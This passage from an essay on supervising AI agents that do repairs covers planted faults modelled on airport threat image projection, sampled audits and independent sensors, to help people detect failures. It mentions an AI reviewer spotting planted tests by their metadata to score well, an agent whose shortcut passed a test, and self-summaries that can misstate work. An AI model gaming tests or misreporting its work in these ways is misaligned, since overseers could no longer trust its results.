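Airports use a related method called threat image projection. It works like this:

1. The screening system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real bag.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
3. The system reveals at once whether it planted one. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. If it did not, staff search the bag.
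4. The system records whether the screener found or missed each planted threat.

This makes targets less rare and also measures how many each screener finds. Becker and colleagues tested the first benefit in the laboratory. In their first experiment, students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with a planted T and feedback to a block of 250 ordinary ones improved detection in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms.

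Their second experiment had two targets, T and O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, people got better at finding that kind but not the other. The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 people, with one target making up 80% of those planted and the other 20%. Overall detection rose from 68% to 76%, although people looked at about as many items as before. They looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently planted target.

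Planted faults are seriously limited as practice for finding unforeseen ones. If a company plants only failed backups, its reviewers will probably get better at finding failed backups and learn little about spotting an intruder. The company should plant many kinds of fault and change them often. It could also hold back a few kinds for a yearly test, to see whether reviewers can find faults they have not practised on.

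The second benefit, measurement, has better evidence from real workplaces. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 planted threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The threats had to be hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them.

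That reliability is acceptable for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score can affect somebody's job. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 planted threats, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

A busy airport collects this many results quickly, but a small review team may not. People at Anthropic read roughly 30 summaries of flagged AI sessions a week. If one of those 30 were planted each week, the company would need almost two years to collect 100 results for the whole team. Planting more cases for a short period would work better, though reviewers would then see a higher rate of faults than usual.

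Planted faults also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, asked 83 screeners to examine 600 images that an airport's system had produced. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other objects, which made it easier to find. They estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%, so the scores slightly overstated detection but were still useful.

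The creation date of a planted computer fault, or the account that made it, can reveal that the fault is a test. An AI reviewer might recognise such a pattern more readily than a person would, and could then score well by detecting tests. The clinic's operator avoided part of this problem by recreating failures that had really happened.

Planted faults may lead staff to dismiss real alerts as tests, much as OpenAI's responders apparently accepted ExploitGym as an innocent explanation for a port sweep. The airport procedure reduces this risk by revealing a plant only after the screener has reported it. An operator could copy that rule and keep a sealed list of planted faults, so that somebody can remove them all afterwards. The faults must also be harmless. For example, an account with no permissions would test whether a reviewer notices strange accounts, without giving an intruder a way in.

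The drawbacks of planting faults may also outweigh the benefits if a second reviewer is available. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

### Applying the methods to AI repairs

Companies and researchers have tried parts of these methods on AI systems, but mostly for other purposes than replacing incidental inspection.

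| Method | What people have tried | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Periods of manual work | Engineers staff ships' engine rooms by day and leave them at night | Engineers handle a random share of the repairs that AI agents could do |
| Repairs traced to raw records | Google's experts review a varied sample of incidents | Reviewers also search those records for unrelated faults |
| Sensors the repairing system cannot alter | Alibaba's firewall exposed its ROME agent's traffic | Operators add such sensors for every kind of automatic repair |
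| Reviewers from another model family | Experiments with planted errors gave mixed results | Such reviewers routinely check live repairs |
| Time and authority | OpenAI lets the person on call end an experiment | Staff have protected time to pursue minor oddities |

The operator should randomly choose which repairs engineers do during periods of manual work. If engineers choose for themselves, they may take the interesting ones, and nobody can then compare what they notice with what the agents report. Suppose engineers do 60 repairs a month by hand, each taking 25 minutes longer than an agent would, or 25 extra hours in total. If 1% of repairs would expose a certain unrelated fault and engineers recognise it half the time, they have a 26% chance of noticing it in a month and a 97% chance in a year. This is too slow for catching an intruder but reasonable for catching a fault that builds up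 gradually.

Reviewers of sampled repairs need to check how the agent worked as well as the result. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, describe a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory's method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. Its answer happened to be close enough for the test to mark it correct, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps. Similarly, an alert can clear after a repair that dealt with the wrong problem.

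Reading the steps takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a simple question about presidents' birthplaces. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 29 minutes to read them. Reading records of that length for a sample of 598 repairs would take 288 hours, or about seven working weeks.

An operator could decide in advance which raw records to check, such as the commands the agent ran and the state of the machine before and after. The model's own summary would be quicker to read, but Passi and Singh warn that such accounts can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The operator would need to save the raw records before any restart, as OpenAI now does with the contents of Rockset's processor registers.

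Those records are trustworthy only if the repairing system cannot change them, so copies should go to storage it cannot reach. A physical sensor with its own wiring and power supply is even more independent, but it needs regular tests.

Planted faults can also show whether a second AI reviewer is worth having. If two models each catch 70 of 100 planted faults and their misses are unrelated, about nine faults will get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 30 will get past both, and the second model adds nothing.

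Passi and Singh divide the supervision of agents into steering their work beforehand, monitoring it as it happens and auditing it afterwards. To monitor the analysis, the laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a walking fly's left and right legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds, but it can miss some errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confused them could attach every label to the wrong video frame without making the plot look wrong.

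Steering includes limits on what an agent can access and instructions about how to do the job. It works best against failures that somebody has already thought of. The laboratory's researchers found it hard to decide how much to specify, because detailed instructions revealed much of the method they wanted to test, while brief ones made mistakes more likely. An operator who isn't running a test can give the details, though writing them takes effort.

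These checks are of little use if the people who find a problem cannot act on it. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide who may stop an agent, inspect its records, withdraw its credentials or make it repeat a task. They also recommend giving this work its own time and staff instead of adding it to a full workload. They drew these recommendations from fieldwork and interviews, and did not test whether following them helps organisations find more faults.

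Manheim and Homewood also propose a framework, based on a review of earlier work, without testing it. They use "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation and "oversight" mainly for finding and correcting them afterwards. Every form of oversight, they argue, depends on the ability to detect failures. They suggest that multiplying three rates can give a simple measure of how well supervision works:

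share of failures dealt with = coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose reviewers sample 5% of repairs, detect half of the failures in them and correct 80% of those they detect. They would correct 2% of all failures. A monitor that checks every repair but detects only 10% of failures would lead to 8% being corrected, given the same correction rate.

The sample looks worse by this measure, which leaves out what the operator learns. If reviewers find one case of a new fault and engineers build a monitor for it, every later repair benefits. An operator should therefore also count how many new monitors came from sampled repairs and how many failures those monitors later caught.

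### Can anyone schedule curiosity?

A defender of incidental inspection could object that Freund and Stoll succeeded because each wanted to understand a discrepancy he could not explain, and that none of these methods supplies that motive. Neither man was working through a list, whereas an inspector with 40 servers to check before lunch has a reason to accept the first plausible explanation and move on.

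The objection is partly right, but an operator can design an inspection to produce discrepancies. Stoll had a discrepancy to investigate because the laboratory expected its accounts to balance to the cent. A server inspection could apply the same standard. Every user account would need a known owner and every program a known purpose, and the processor time used by all the programs would have to add up to the server's total. Anything left over would stay open until somebody explained it. This would take much more work than a quick look, so an operator might do it for a few randomly chosen servers a month.

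AI systems may also be able to look for oddities without being told what to find. An agent can spend three hours on a strange log entry without falling behind if the operator runs another copy to do its other work. The evidence so far comes only from tests of related tasks. The backdoor detector Lily didn't need a description of each backdoor, but it searched for only one type of unusual behaviour. The models in SecRespond were weak at finding signs of intrusion that had raised no alert, and Wu's automatic observer looked only for known patterns of failure.

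None of these tests gave an agent an ordinary repair and counted the unrelated faults it reported. Researchers could do that by planting unrelated faults on half the machines and giving three groups of agents the same repair. One group would receive only the repair task, the second would also be told to report anything odd, and the third would have extra time to investigate. The planted faults should include kinds that the agents' instructions do not mention. The comparison would show whether a simple instruction is enough to get agents to report unrelated faults, and the machines without planted faults would show how many false reports it produces.

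False reports could easily be the main drawback. If agents make 10,000 repairs a day and report a harmless oddity in one of every 20, people will receive 500 of these reports a day, and checking them at ten minutes each would take 83 hours. The nuclear industry has the same problem sorting reports, but on a much smaller scale.

An experiment that Becker and colleagues describe suggests a way to limit this. Taylor and colleagues asked people which item most resembled a target, instead of whether a target was present. The rare-target effect disappeared, but in another study it returned when people then had to decide whether the item they had chosen was a target. An operator could therefore have agents rank the strangest things they saw each day and have engineers investigate the top 20, without first asking anyone whether they look serious. At half an hour each, that would take ten hours of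 work a day. Nobody would have to set a threshold for what counts as odd, but an important oddity could still rank below the top 20.

Manheim and Homewood doubt that any supervision can be sufficient for future autonomous systems whose risks nobody has identified. A search without a set target would be one of the few methods that could find such a risk early. To judge how well such a search works, an operator would need to record faults found in other ways and check whether the agents had already seen them but ranked them too low.
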